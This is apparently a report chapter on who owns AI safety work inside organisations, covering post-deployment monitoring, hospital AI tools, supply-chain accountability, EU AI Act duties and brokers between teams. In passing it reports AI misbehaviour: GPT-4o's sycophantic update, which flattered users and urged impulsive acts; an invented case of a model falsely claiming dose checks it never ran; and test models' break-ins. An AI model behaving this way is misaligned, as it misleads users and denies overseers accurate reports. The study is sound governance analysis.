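Someone who follows up a problem that falls between teams has less time for the work their own manager will judge. In *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability* (2017), Babcock, Recalde and colleagues studied tasks that help an organisation but do little for the career of the person who does them. Repeating the dose test is a good example. Everyone at the developer wants it done but would prefer that someone else do it.

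The researchers first looked at a large public university that had emailed 3,271 faculty members to ask for committee volunteers. Only 3.7 per cent volunteered, and the rate was 7.0 per cent among women and 2.6 per cent among men. As a result, women held 37.5 per cent of the committee seats, though they made up about a quarter of the faculty. The researchers then designed a game to test whether women volunteered more because they liked committee work more.

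In the game, 150 students played ten rounds in anonymous groups of three. Each group had two minutes for one member to press a button. If nobody pressed it, all three received $1. If someone did, that person received $1.25 and the other two received $2 each. Each student therefore earned more by volunteering than if nobody did, but earned the most when someone else volunteered.

A rough benchmark from game theory is the probability of volunteering at which each of three equally willing players expects to earn the same by volunteering as by waiting. Here it is 23.2 per cent, which gives the group only a 54 per cent chance of finding a volunteer. The students succeeded in 84 per cent of rounds, but two-thirds of the volunteers waited until the last two seconds, and the success rate fell from 88 per cent in the first five rounds to 80 per cent in the last five.

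Women volunteered in 3.4 of the ten rounds on average, and men in 2.3. The difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the game with all-female and all-male groups. A likely reason is that everyone in mixed groups expected a woman to step in, so the men waited longer. A greater liking for such tasks among women can't explain why the difference disappeared. In another version, an outsider could ask one member of the group to volunteer. The outsiders asked women more often, and women were also more likely to agree.

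The players were mostly 18 or 19 years old and had a few dollars at stake, so the effect may differ in size among engineers. None of the interview studies measured whether women at AI companies do more of the unrewarded safety work. But the game suggests that when someone asks openly for help, the task tends to go to whoever people expect to say yes, who may not be the best qualified or have the most time. The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *women more often volunteer for tasks that hinder their promotability* lists remedies including assigning such tasks instead of asking for volunteers, and recognising them in annual performance reviews.

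Relying on volunteers is also bad for the company because they choose where to help. One advocate in the 2025 study found working with people who didn't care about responsible AI so draining that they mostly stopped trying and concentrated on those who did. Ali and colleagues also found that ethics staff worked closely with willing teams and sometimes gave up on indifferent ones. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it leaves the least help for the teams that probably need it most.

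### From ethics staff to frontier safety teams

None of these studies focuses on the teams that test frontier models for dangerous capabilities or misalignment, and some of the findings probably apply only weakly to those teams. Frontier safety work is well paid. OpenAI advertised a base salary of more than half a million dollars for its head of preparedness, whereas some responsible-AI work had no budget. Frontier developers also decide in advance what they will do if tests produce certain results. OpenAI had done this before it tested Astra, so nobody had to persuade a reluctant product manager that the result mattered.

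Company size may also matter. Most participants in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues worked at companies with at least 80,000 staff. Their position is much closer to that of a researcher at Google DeepMind, which belongs to a very large company, than to that of a researcher at a younger developer, who may know the executives personally. Knowing them could make it easier to report a problem, but could also make the outcome depend even more on personal relationships.

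The split between measuring and deciding applies better to frontier developers, since even OpenAI's advisory group of company leaders can only make recommendations. Reorganisations affect them too. OpenAI's specialists on dangerous capabilities had new reporting lines within months of getting a new head. A frontier evaluator who has a test result but no threshold, such as 1.4 per cent false dose checks, is in much the same position as the ethics staff of 2023, who could report a problem and hope that somebody acted.

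The findings on unrewarded work may apply even to people whose whole job is safety. An alignment researcher can build a career on discovering that models claim to have done checks they haven't done, but running the same test on each new version won't produce another paper. A high salary doesn't reward that repeat testing if the researcher's manager counts only new results. Comparing what a developer's safety staff did over the year with what their performance reviews mention would be a fairly easy way to find out whether this happens there.

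In April 2026, Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to its security effort, which shows that a developer needn't wait for volunteers. None of the ethics staff in these studies could have arranged that. But Anthropic chose the problems the engineers worked on, and the test machines at Irregular weren't among them. Anyone who wondered that spring whether those machines were offline would probably have had to check on top of their assigned work.

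## Monitoring AI systems after release

**Post-deployment monitoring** means watching how a model behaves and how people use it after release, and acting on the findings. It has to continue as long as anyone uses the model, so it needs an owner for much longer than a test does. It also tends to involve at least two organisations. In the invented hospital case, the hospital had the four false claims in its records, the developer could correct the model, and a phone call was the only link between them.

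### Six steps, two partial views

Monitoring is a series of tasks. The table shows the usual arrangement when a hospital pays to use a model that runs on the developer's servers, though contracts vary.

| Step | What the developer can see | What the deployer can see | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect records | Requests and answers, if the contract and privacy law allow it to keep them | Patients' charts, and what doctors did with the answers | Each keeps its own half |
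| Detect a problem | Patterns across many customers | A wrong answer next to the correct chart | The developer for misuse, and whoever happens to notice for mistakes |
| Judge its severity | How common the fault is | What the fault could do to a patient | Often nobody, because each side has half the facts |
| Decide what to do | The cost of withdrawing the model from everyone | The cost of switching the tool off in one hospital | Senior people on each side, for their own organisation |
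| Repair | Training, filters and earlier versions | Settings, staff instructions and workarounds | The developer for the model, the deployer for how staff use it |
| Tell those affected | Its customers, but seldom their patients | Its own doctors and patients | The developer for customers, the deployer for patients |

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that signs of an incident may be scattered among partner companies, cloud providers and businesses that build on a model, so no single organisation can see them all. Automatic detection also misses many incidents. The paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

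Doing one step well doesn't help much if nobody is responsible for the next. Anthropic had records of its test models' break-ins for months before anyone read them. Judging severity is probably the step most easily missed when two organisations are involved. The developer may know that 1.4 per cent of dose checks are false but need the hospital's doctors to explain what a wrong dose would do on a particular ward, and those doctors may not know the rate.

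### OpenAI's sycophantic update

OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT, so it is responsible for all six steps. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, that made it noticeably more **sycophantic**, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

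OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Staff evaluated the combined model before its release, but none of their tests were designed to detect sycophancy.

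| Evidence before release | What it suggested | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of behaviour | The model generally looked good | A sycophancy test that every release had to go through |
| A trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version | Data detailed enough to distinguish helpful answers from flattering ones |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off | An explicit request to look for sycophancy |
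| Research on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users | The company already knew of related risks | A link from the research to the release process |

The numbers were good, but the testers were uneasy. OpenAI released the update and later described this as "the wrong call". The account uses "we" throughout, so it's unclear which person or committee decided. Whoever decided apparently knew about the testers' doubts and had the authority to wait, so someone was responsible for the release decision itself.

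The lack of a sycophancy test for GPT-4o looks like a case of safety work that fell between teams. OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy in the model for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. Yet nobody seems to have been responsible for creating a test to run before each release. The safety tests that could block a release focused on harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mostly to track its overall progress.

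OpenAI did much better after the release. Its staff watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they could see the model was misbehaving. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days.

A hospital and its supplier would struggle to match that, because OpenAI had the records, the authority and an earlier version to restore, all within one company. The change was also large enough to notice within days. A model that misreports 1.4 per cent of its dose checks could go undetected through a weekend of user feedback, and so might a model that flatters users more mildly, since people who enjoy flattery have little reason to complain.

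Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was indirect or rested on testers' judgement. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. The first promise matters most here because it makes testers' doubts a formal part of the release decision. But OpenAI did not specify who could block a release on those grounds.

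### The nurses who made Sepsis Watch work

Sepsis is a deadly complication of infection that doctors can treat but often struggle to recognise early. Duke University and its health system built a tool called Sepsis Watch to estimate which emergency patients were likely to develop it. While the tool was in development, Elish (2018) spent about 20 hours interviewing staff and 15 hours observing two departments. Elish and Watkins then followed the tool's introduction in *Repairing Innovation*.

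Royer (2020) describes the routine in a summary of the study for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The tool read emergency department patients' records and showed their risk on a tablet. A rapid response nurse, who worked elsewhere and didn't see these patients, checked the tablet and called the doctor about anyone at high risk. The doctor decided whether to start treatment, and the tool tracked the treatment until it was complete.

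According to DIHI's *Sepsis Watch™*, an account from the Duke institute behind the project, the team worked out the routine with the nurses in the months before the tool went live on 5 November 2018. The team hadn't planned for the work of getting doctors to act on the nurses' calls. Nurses were now telling doctors which patients might have sepsis, which reversed the usual hierarchy. Hospital managers saw the emergency department as the main place to catch sepsis, but its doctors didn't consider the disease a priority and complained that the tool limited their discretion.

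The tool also gave no reasons for its estimates. Doctors asked one nurse, Dina Sarro, why it had flagged a patient. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," she says in WIRED's *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. The nurses learned how to present a risk score so that doctors would follow it up, without annoying them too much. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* adds that they drew on their knowledge of the team's schedules. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work", because a new tool breaks habits and relationships that somebody then has to mend.

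The nurses' job was to call doctors over whom they had no authority. They were appointed to link the tool to the emergency department, but this worked only because they had skills that nobody had included in the plan. In the table of steps, they connected detecting a problem with deciding what to do.

Hospital managers reported that the tool had "dramatically improved" the care of patients with sepsis. Elish and Watkins wonder whether the nurses' calls contributed more to this than the alerts themselves, by keeping sepsis on doctors' minds. If so, a hospital that monitored only the accuracy of the predictions could miss the main reason care had improved. It might cut the nurses' hours, see no change in accuracy and not understand why patients were doing worse.

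This evidence comes from a single hospital system, Duke, which is unusual because it built its own tool. Its nurses could reach the software's designers, yet much of the work was still missing from the plan. Hospitals that buy a tool also have to deal with a supplier. Many American hospitals adopted a sepsis model from Epic, the leading supplier of electronic health records, but according to Scientific American, the model proved much less accurate in later tests than Epic's marketing had suggested. Epic responds that patients did better in studies of the model's use in clinical care, and that it has since released an improved second version.

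### How many hospitals monitor their tools

The best figures come from a yearly survey of American hospitals. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that in 2024, 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive AI, which estimates things like a patient's risk of returning to hospital. The table covers the hospitals that used it.

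| What the hospital checked in 2024 | All or most models | Some or a few models | Respondent didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Performance after introduction | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Adding the first two columns gives a more flattering figure, with 79 per cent of these hospitals monitoring their tools after introducing them. (The figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.) Hardly any hospitals reported doing no monitoring. But in almost one in five, the respondent didn't know, despite supposedly being the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. Someone else in the hospital may well have been monitoring the tools, but the person most likely to receive a supplier's warning about a model might not have known whom to tell.

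About three-quarters of the hospitals named several groups or people as accountable for evaluating predictive AI. More than half named at least three, and a quarter named four. A special AI committee was the most common answer, at 66 per cent, followed by department heads at 60 per cent. IT staff came last, at 41 per cent. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors all check the same financial models. The comparison holds only if each group in a hospital knows which part of the checking is its own. The survey didn't cover that, so a hospital that named three groups could have three careful layers of checking, or three groups that each rely on the other two.

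About half of the hospitals responded, and they assessed themselves. A "yes" could mean a monthly comparison with patients' outcomes or one meeting a year.

Hospitals have since adopted newer tools. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77 per cent used generative AI in 2025, up from 32 per cent in 2024. A third used it to summarise charts for handovers between nurses. Of the hospitals with any kind of AI, 88 per cent had tools from a company other than their records supplier, and many had tools from both. Each supplier adds another boundary between organisations. Generated summaries are also harder to monitor than risk scores, because somebody has to read a summary against the chart, whereas a score can be compared with what later happened to the patient.

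In October and November 2025, the market research company Black Book asked 182 hospital leaders directly about ownership in a smaller survey, *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates*. HIT Consultant (2025) reported that 33 per cent said unclear ownership between IT, quality and safety, and compliance teams slowed them down, and that only 29 per cent had put AI policies into force. Surveys like this are less reliable than the national one, but the complaint is consistent with the long lists of accountable groups in the national survey.

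Suppliers may be doing less than hospitals. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a finding by Dolin and colleagues that only 9 per cent of AI health tools registered with the American regulator included a plan for surveillance after deployment. A company can monitor its tools without such a plan, but then its customers can't easily tell what it is looking for.

### What developers disclose

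Sidhu and colleagues also read the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and recorded which monitoring practices each mentioned. These are the totals from their company-by-company table.

| Practice | Clearly described | Vague | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring of users | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Channels for reporting problems | 6 | 0 | 5 |
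| Monitoring of the model's output | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Red teaming, or deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Routes for staff to escalate concerns or blow the whistle | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Tracing output after it leaves the developer | 2 | 0 | 9 |

The last row is the most relevant to deployers, and only Microsoft and NVIDIA described methods that fit it. NVIDIA's framework includes watermarks that let others identify its models' output, and Microsoft sells customers a service for monitoring the AI applications they build. The other nine developers may have such methods, but none appear in their frameworks, so a deployer such as a hospital would have to ask them.

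About half of the frameworks described a dedicated process for responding to incidents. OpenAI's framework cited a response plan without giving operational details. Microsoft was more specific than most about who does the work. It requires its product teams to have a repeatable process for collecting user feedback and dealing with problems after release. This assigns the task to teams that have a budget and engineers but also want the product to succeed.

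Sidhu and colleagues caution that public frameworks don't reflect everything companies do. Their entry for Anthropic, for example, shows no mention of monitoring users, yet Anthropic has a tool called Clio that analyses conversations while protecting privacy. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) complain that Clio covered only people using Anthropic's own app, not businesses that connect to its models through an **API**, a link between two computer systems. A hospital's summary tool would normally use such a link.

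Strauss and colleagues mainly examined what developers study. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research. Only 4 per cent of the companies' safety papers and 6 per cent of the universities' dealt with high-stakes issues that arise when models are in use, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and hallucinations. The companies increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release.

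The researchers blame incentives, because companies have the best data on how their products behave in use but also the most to lose from publishing bad news about them. This is plausible for the companies but doesn't explain why the universities' share was almost as low. Academics usually can't get the data, as the researchers stress. The count also relied on an AI model and on keywords in titles and abstracts, and it would miss good monitoring that didn't lead to a paper. For example, OpenAI noticed its sycophancy problem by watching feedback, which would not normally be published as research.

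Monitoring is easy to postpone, even for people who study risk. To keep the scope manageable, Ziosi and colleagues left monitoring and review out of their list of open problems in risk management, though they may add it later.

### How responsibility gets lost along a supply chain

So far the hospital has bought its tool directly from the developer, but often there is another company between them. For example, a developer might train a general model, and a records company might connect it to a drug database, write its instructions and sell the result to hospitals. The developer has tested the model, but never with that database. The records company has tested the connection and assumes that the model's reports of its own actions are accurate. The hospital has checked that summaries appear in the right place. None of them has tested whether the finished tool actually does the dose checks it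 lists as done.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*, argue that such a system's behaviour depends on several organisations working together, so examining any one of them will not explain it. They describe an "accountability horizon", the point in the chain beyond which an organisation can no longer see who is involved or what they do. The developer may lie beyond the hospital's horizon, and the hospital might not know which model its records company currently uses.

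Even when problems are visible, safety work can go undone because people consider it outside their responsibility. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Many thought the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were beyond their power, ability or responsibility. They often assumed that the work belonged to whoever came before or after them in the supply chain, or left it to lower-status staff. Widder and Nafus connect this to modularity, which means building software from separate parts so that engineers can work on one part without understanding the rest.

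Modularity also makes large systems possible, and no engineer can investigate every use of a general-purpose component. Widder and Nafus therefore want people to take responsibility for the relationships they do have, such as those with the teams who use their code, rather than oversee everything. In the example, the developer's engineers can't inspect every hospital, but they could tell the records company that the model sometimes claims to have done checks it hasn't done.

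API customers need such warnings because they may not get the same protections as the developer's own users. Strauss and colleagues write that much of the extra training and many of the filters in an app like ChatGPT may be absent when another company uses the model through an API. That company is then responsible for adding safeguards, and the researchers found little or no published evidence on how many companies do so or how well.

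### What the EU AI Act asks of each side

The EU's AI Act divides the monitoring of high-risk systems between providers and deployers. High-risk systems include many AI-based medical devices and tools for hiring or credit scoring. A provider is roughly the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. In the example, the records company would be the system's provider, and the developer would have separate duties as the provider of the underlying model.

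Article 72 requires providers to have a monitoring plan and to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the risk. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Deployers with reason to think the system is dangerous must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which comes close to requiring that someone be responsible for the work.

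The two articles fit together fairly well but leave a gap. The provider relies partly on deployers for data, and deployers monitor the system based on the provider's instructions. If those instructions don't mention false claims about dose checks, the hospital may not look for them, and the provider may take the lack of reports as a sign that there are none.

Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents to the authorities within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for most other cases. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the definition of a serious incident covers harm that has happened but not near misses. Six false dose checks would not count if the doses were correct, although other hospitals could use the warning.

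Not all of these duties apply as of December 2026. The Act originally set a start date of August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, Articles 26 and 72 don't yet apply to an AI-based medical device. They apply to a bank that scores borrowers with AI only if the postponement didn't take effect in time.

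The developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to track and report serious incidents since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. Articles 26 and 72 would probably not have covered ChatGPT's sycophancy even if they had applied at the time, because they cover high-risk systems, and a general chatbot doesn't become one merely because people ask it for personal advice.

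### Should the deployer own monitoring?

It seems natural to give monitoring to the deployer, which chose to use the system and is closest to the harm. A hospital can compare an AI-written summary with the patient's chart, ask the doctor what happened next, and switch the system off the same day. The developer can see that a summary lists a dose of 50 milligrams, but it usually can't tell whether that dose was right for the patient.

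Closeness is much less useful for rare faults. Suppose a fault occurs once in every 5,000 summaries, and 300 hospitals each produce 1,000 summaries a month. Each hospital would see one case every five months on average, and would probably dismiss it as a slip. Together, the hospitals would see about 60 cases a month, enough for someone with access to all of them to recognise a pattern.

The developer doesn't have to be the one who monitors a system after release, but it is often best placed to do so. It can search its logs for cases where the system said it had checked a database but never queried it, as long as the queries pass through its servers and it is allowed to keep the records. It can't use the logs to find a summary that omits a patient's allergy, because the omission is visible only to someone who has the patient's chart. Hospitals therefore have to look for faults like this and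 report them to the developer, which has to look for the others and warn hospitals about them.

Deployers also can't monitor changes they don't know about. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't proactively announced the April 2025 update, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. A hospital that had tested a model in March would have had no reason to repeat the tests if its supplier changed the model in April without telling it.

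Deployers also differ in their resources. Chang and colleagues found that small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to report checking their models for accuracy and bias. If the law or a contract made each deployer solely responsible for monitoring, it would be weakest at the hospitals with the fewest specialists. A developer could also use such a contract to shift blame to a hospital without giving it the logs or engineers it needs.

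*AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a November 2026 brief in which the American Medical Association gave doctors, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities and argued that all of them must be accountable for their part. This is fairer than leaving everything to the hospital, but people who each do their own part can still leave a gap, as the teams in the invented case did.

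Deployers should therefore own only some of the steps in monitoring. The hospital should own the search for harm to its patients and the decision to stop using the tool, because it has the patient charts and the authority to make that decision. The developer should look for patterns across customers, repair the model and warn other deployers. Judging severity requires both the hospital and the developer, so each needs a named person who can call the other and get an answer. In the invented case, other hospitals using the same version would have heard about the false claims only if someone at the developer had the job of telling them.

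## When brokers close gaps and when they profit from them

In the invented hospital case, suppose the hospital and the developer's alignment researcher communicate only through a product manager. She could introduce the researcher to one of the doctors so they could compare cases directly, or she could keep relaying messages and remain the one person both sides need. Most people in her position say they would rather make the introduction, but there is some evidence that companies reward them more for remaining the intermediary.

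### Three kinds of broker

In 1908, the sociologist Georg Simmel described the *tertius gaudens*, a third party who benefits from a division between two others. Burt built on the idea in his 1992 book *Structural Holes*. A **profiting broker** gains from keeping the parties apart. *Network Brokerage* (Kwon, Rondi and colleagues, 2020), a review of 170 studies, describes two ways to profit. The broker can control what passes between the parties, or play them off against each other, which works only if they offer much the same thing, like two suppliers competing for a contract.

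A **joining broker** brings the parties together. David Obstfeld introduced the term *tertius iungens*, the third who joins, in *Social Networks, the Tertius Iungens Orientation, and Involvement in Innovation* (2005). In his account, joining brokers introduce strangers and also help people who already know each other work together in new ways. The second role is useful for safety work because teams that meet every day can still leave a task without an owner. Some joining brokers step back after the introduction, while others stay on to coordinate.

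A **translating broker** keeps carrying information between two groups and putting it into terms each can use, without joining the groups or exploiting the gap between them. Obstfeld, Borgatti and Davis (2014), in *Brokerage as a process*, call a similar role a "conduit". Translating can be a sensible permanent arrangement. Kwon and colleagues mention the Federal Reserve Bank in a large city, which handles many transactions between smaller banks so that they don't have to deal with each other directly.

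The product manager could take any of these roles with the four false claims that the hospital found.

| Kind of broker | What the product manager does | What happens when she changes jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Profiting | Tells the researcher about two of the four cases, presents his fix to the hospital as her own work, and discourages either side from calling the other | The link disappears, and nobody knows what she left out |
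| Translating | Turns the doctors' notes into something the researcher can search for in the logs, and his findings into advice for the ward | The link is broken until somebody else learns to do the same |
| Joining | Sets up a call between the researcher and the doctor who found the cases | The two can carry on, if their managers give them time |

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a broker is profiting from a gap or translating across it, because in both cases every message goes through one person. These labels also describe a broker's behaviour better than their character. Some researchers reviewed by Kwon and colleagues argue that the same broker may separate people for one task and join them for another.

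### Joining brokers at a car maker

Obstfeld wanted to know whether joining brokers are more involved in getting new things done. He studied a division of about 1,000 people at a Detroit car manufacturer while it was designing a new car. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, he sent a survey to all 440 professional employees and received 152 replies, a response rate of about 35 per cent. He also observed work at the company.

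The survey measured how inclined people were to bring others together, and included questions about their contacts to see how many structural holes each person had. Obstfeld had also listed 73 innovations from the design process, and he asked the employees whether they had been involved in them and how deeply.

People more inclined to connect others were more involved in innovation. So were people whose contacts tended to know one another, which means they had fewer structural holes in their networks. Technical knowledge and knowledge of people in other departments were mostly associated with more involvement too.

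This seems to conflict with Burt's finding that managers whose networks had more structural holes had better ideas, but the two studies measured different things. Obstfeld argues that a sparse network helps people find ideas but makes it harder to gather the people and resources to carry them out.

The study has limits. Almost two-thirds of the employees didn't reply, and those who did reported their own inclinations and involvement. People who enjoy thinking of themselves as connectors may overstate both. Working on an innovation also introduces people to each other, so a dense network could result from involvement rather than cause it. An engineer who helped with ten innovations also wasn't necessarily responsible for any of them.

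### Why a broker might leave a gap open

Burt's picture of the broker's advantage suggests a pessimistic argument:

1. Brokers have an advantage because they are the only link between two groups.
2. If a broker closes the gap, the advantage ends.
3. People protect their advantages.
4. So brokers leave gaps open.

If this is right, the well-connected staff a developer relies on to close gaps between teams are the people who lose the most when those gaps close.

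A broker can have some advantages without being the only link between two groups. The alignment researcher hears things early by reading the evaluations team's channel, and he would lose little if ten other people read it too. But the product manager's control over what the hospital and the developer learn depends on her being the only link between them. If the hospital had a second contact at the developer, it could check what she told it, and she would find it much harder to play the two sides off against each other.

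Brokers can lose an advantage when they close a gap. Kwon and colleagues report that brokers gain less from long-lasting relationships, because the people they connect come to depend on them less. But brokers often find new gaps. In one study in the review, 7.5 per cent of structural holes had closed by a later period and 13 per cent had stayed open, while a much larger number were new. Obstfeld's results suggest that connecting people may also bring advantages, since those who did it were involved in more of the work that mattered to the company.

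Brokers also can't count on keeping an advantage by guarding it. Burt followed bankers for four years and found that relationships across structural holes decayed quickly.

Most people say they would not exploit a gap between others for their own advantage. *Harvesting value from brokerage* (Soda, Tortoriello and Iorio, 2018) studied brokers at a global consumer products company. According to Todesco's *How to Extract Value from Your Position in a Corporate Network*, an article for the researchers' university, nearly 400 human resources employees on five continents said what they would do in a described situation. Eighty-five per cent preferred "collaborating", or linking people so that they could share information. Only 11.5 per cent preferred "arbitraging", or exploiting others' lack of it, and the rest chose something in between.

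The researchers also found that brokers who preferred arbitraging were 14 per cent more likely to have an above-average performance evaluation, while those who preferred collaborating were 16 per cent less likely to have one. Tortoriello's explanation is that brokers are often the source of new ideas, and that a broker who shares an idea freely "can end up losing the ownership" of it.

So the company seems to have rewarded the behaviour that most of its staff said they disliked. But what people say they prefer in a survey is weak evidence of how they act, and few people like to describe themselves as withholding information. Evaluations also reflect only what managers notice, so the collaborating brokers may have done more for the company than their evaluations suggest.

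By contrast, *Social Brokerage, Psychology, and Innovation in Intra-organizational Networks*, a Purdue University dissertation, reports that people who joined others together performed better afterwards, although the benefit shrank as they did more of it. It measured performance as getting new things done, whereas Soda and colleagues used the company's evaluations. It is quite possible that joining others helps people get things done but their employers don't credit them for it.

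How brokers behave seems to depend on the relationship. Quintane and Carnabuci (2016), in *How Do Brokers Broker?*, analysed about eight months of emails at a medium-sized organisation whose staff did knowledge-intensive work, tracking how information travelled between two people through a third. Compared with people in dense networks, brokers were more likely to remain the intermediary in short-term exchanges with colleagues outside their usual circle, but among long-standing contacts they were more likely to help the two people deal with each other directly.

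The finding about short-term exchanges is the more robust of the two. When the researchers analyzed long-term ties alone, the brokers' tendency to join people was no longer statistically significant. They initially excluded emails with more than one recipient, even though copying in both people is the easiest way to introduce them, but the results hardly changed when they included emails with up to four recipients.

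This is a problem for safety warnings, which often begin as short exchanges between people who rarely talk. If the product manager and the researcher have never worked together, the email study suggests that she is more likely to relay his question to the hospital than to connect them. Her reasons needn't be selfish, since relaying one question is quicker than arranging a call, and she may not want to trouble a customer with a stranger.

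She may also not realise that she is the only link. According to Kwon and colleagues, people are poor at seeing structural holes and tend to assume that their contacts know each other when they don't. Feeling powerful makes people more willing to act as brokers but worse at noticing opportunities to do so. A senior product manager could therefore assume that the researcher already talks to the hospital and leave the gap open.

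The pessimistic argument is therefore too general. It fits a broker who controls the only channel and whose manager rewards her for ideas she can claim as her own, but it is much weaker where colleagues have dealt with each other for years or where the broker's only advantage is hearing things early.

### Interpreters who gain influence

A broker who translates can gain power without meaning to, particularly if nobody can check the translation. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) follows one such case over 31 months. The Dutch police had introduced a learning algorithm to predict crime, and had a group of intelligence officers explain its predictions to police managers.

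The officers began as messengers who passed on the algorithm's predictions. Later they became interpreters, who tried to explain the predictions, and finally what the researchers call curators, who substituted their own judgement for the algorithm's output. By then, they had far more influence than when they began.

The officers couldn't have closed this gap by introducing the managers to the people who built the system. The algorithm was opaque, so the officers had no reliable way to learn why it had made a particular prediction, and the managers had no way to tell a good explanation from a guess. The officers' own judgement may have been better than the prediction, but managers who believe they are using an algorithm need to know when they are using an officer's opinion instead.

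The same could happen with an evaluator who explains test results to a release committee. If the committee can't read the logs, it has to accept her account of whether a false dose check is a quirk or a warning. She then has some of the deputy's power over the release without any of the accountability. Giving the committee the logs along with her summary would help only if one of its members could understand them.

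Go-betweens can also be useful because they keep two groups apart. In *Brokerage Professions and Implementing Reform in an Age of Experts* (2014), Katherine Kellogg studied a reform in American health care that depended on professionals who weren't used to working together. Lower-status go-betweens helped them carry it out, partly by acting as a buffer between them. The professionals might have resisted the reform if it had pushed them into constant direct contact.

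The police officers gained influence over a decision, while Kellogg's go-betweens got work done for people who outranked them. The nurses who ran Sepsis Watch at Duke were much more like Kellogg's go-betweens. Neither field study involved an AI developer, but both suggest that a broker can stay in the middle without exploiting anyone. It matters more whether the people on either side can check what the broker tells them, and whether the work gets done.

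### Why both sides distrust brokers

A broker usually belongs more to one side than the other, or to neither, and each side hears only part of what the broker says. The hospital doesn't know how the product manager describes it to her colleagues, and they don't know what she has promised the hospital. Even if she is honest, each side can suspect her of favouring the other.

Kwon and colleagues summarise three reasons, given by Stovel, Golub and Meyersson Milgrom in 2011, why brokers' relationships tend to break down. The ties are often weak to begin with. The broker faces conflicting demands from people who don't deal with each other. And because the broker could profit from knowing more than either side, both sides have reason to doubt the broker's motives. That suspicion can damage a broker who tries to connect the two sides as much as one who profits from the gap, since the two sides can't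 easily tell which kind they are dealing with.

Often there is also nobody to repair the damage. Two members of the same team who fall out have colleagues who know them both, but the product manager and the doctor may have no one in common who could explain that a delayed reply was an oversight.

Brokers with strong ties to both sides can have the hardest time. If a broker is a full member of two close groups and the only link between them, both groups will watch the broker and expect loyalty. Kwon and colleagues quote the network researcher David Krackhardt's phrase for this, "ties that torture". Brokering can hurt the broker when an organisation has split into "us" and "them".

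One response is to be visibly impartial. In 1994, Roger Gould and Roberto Fernandez, who devised the five types of broker described earlier, discussed how an impartial third party can calm a conflict between two others. But brokers can easily lose a reputation for impartiality, and they lose influence when they seem to be pursuing their own interests. Trust also affects whether brokers can bear the role. SDA Bocconi, a business school in Milan, describes a later study by Tortoriello, Soda and Gomez-Solorzano and warns that jobs spanning several departments can become draining and ineffective for people who lack close, stable relationships at work.

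### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had also worked on the investigation and on commitments between companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

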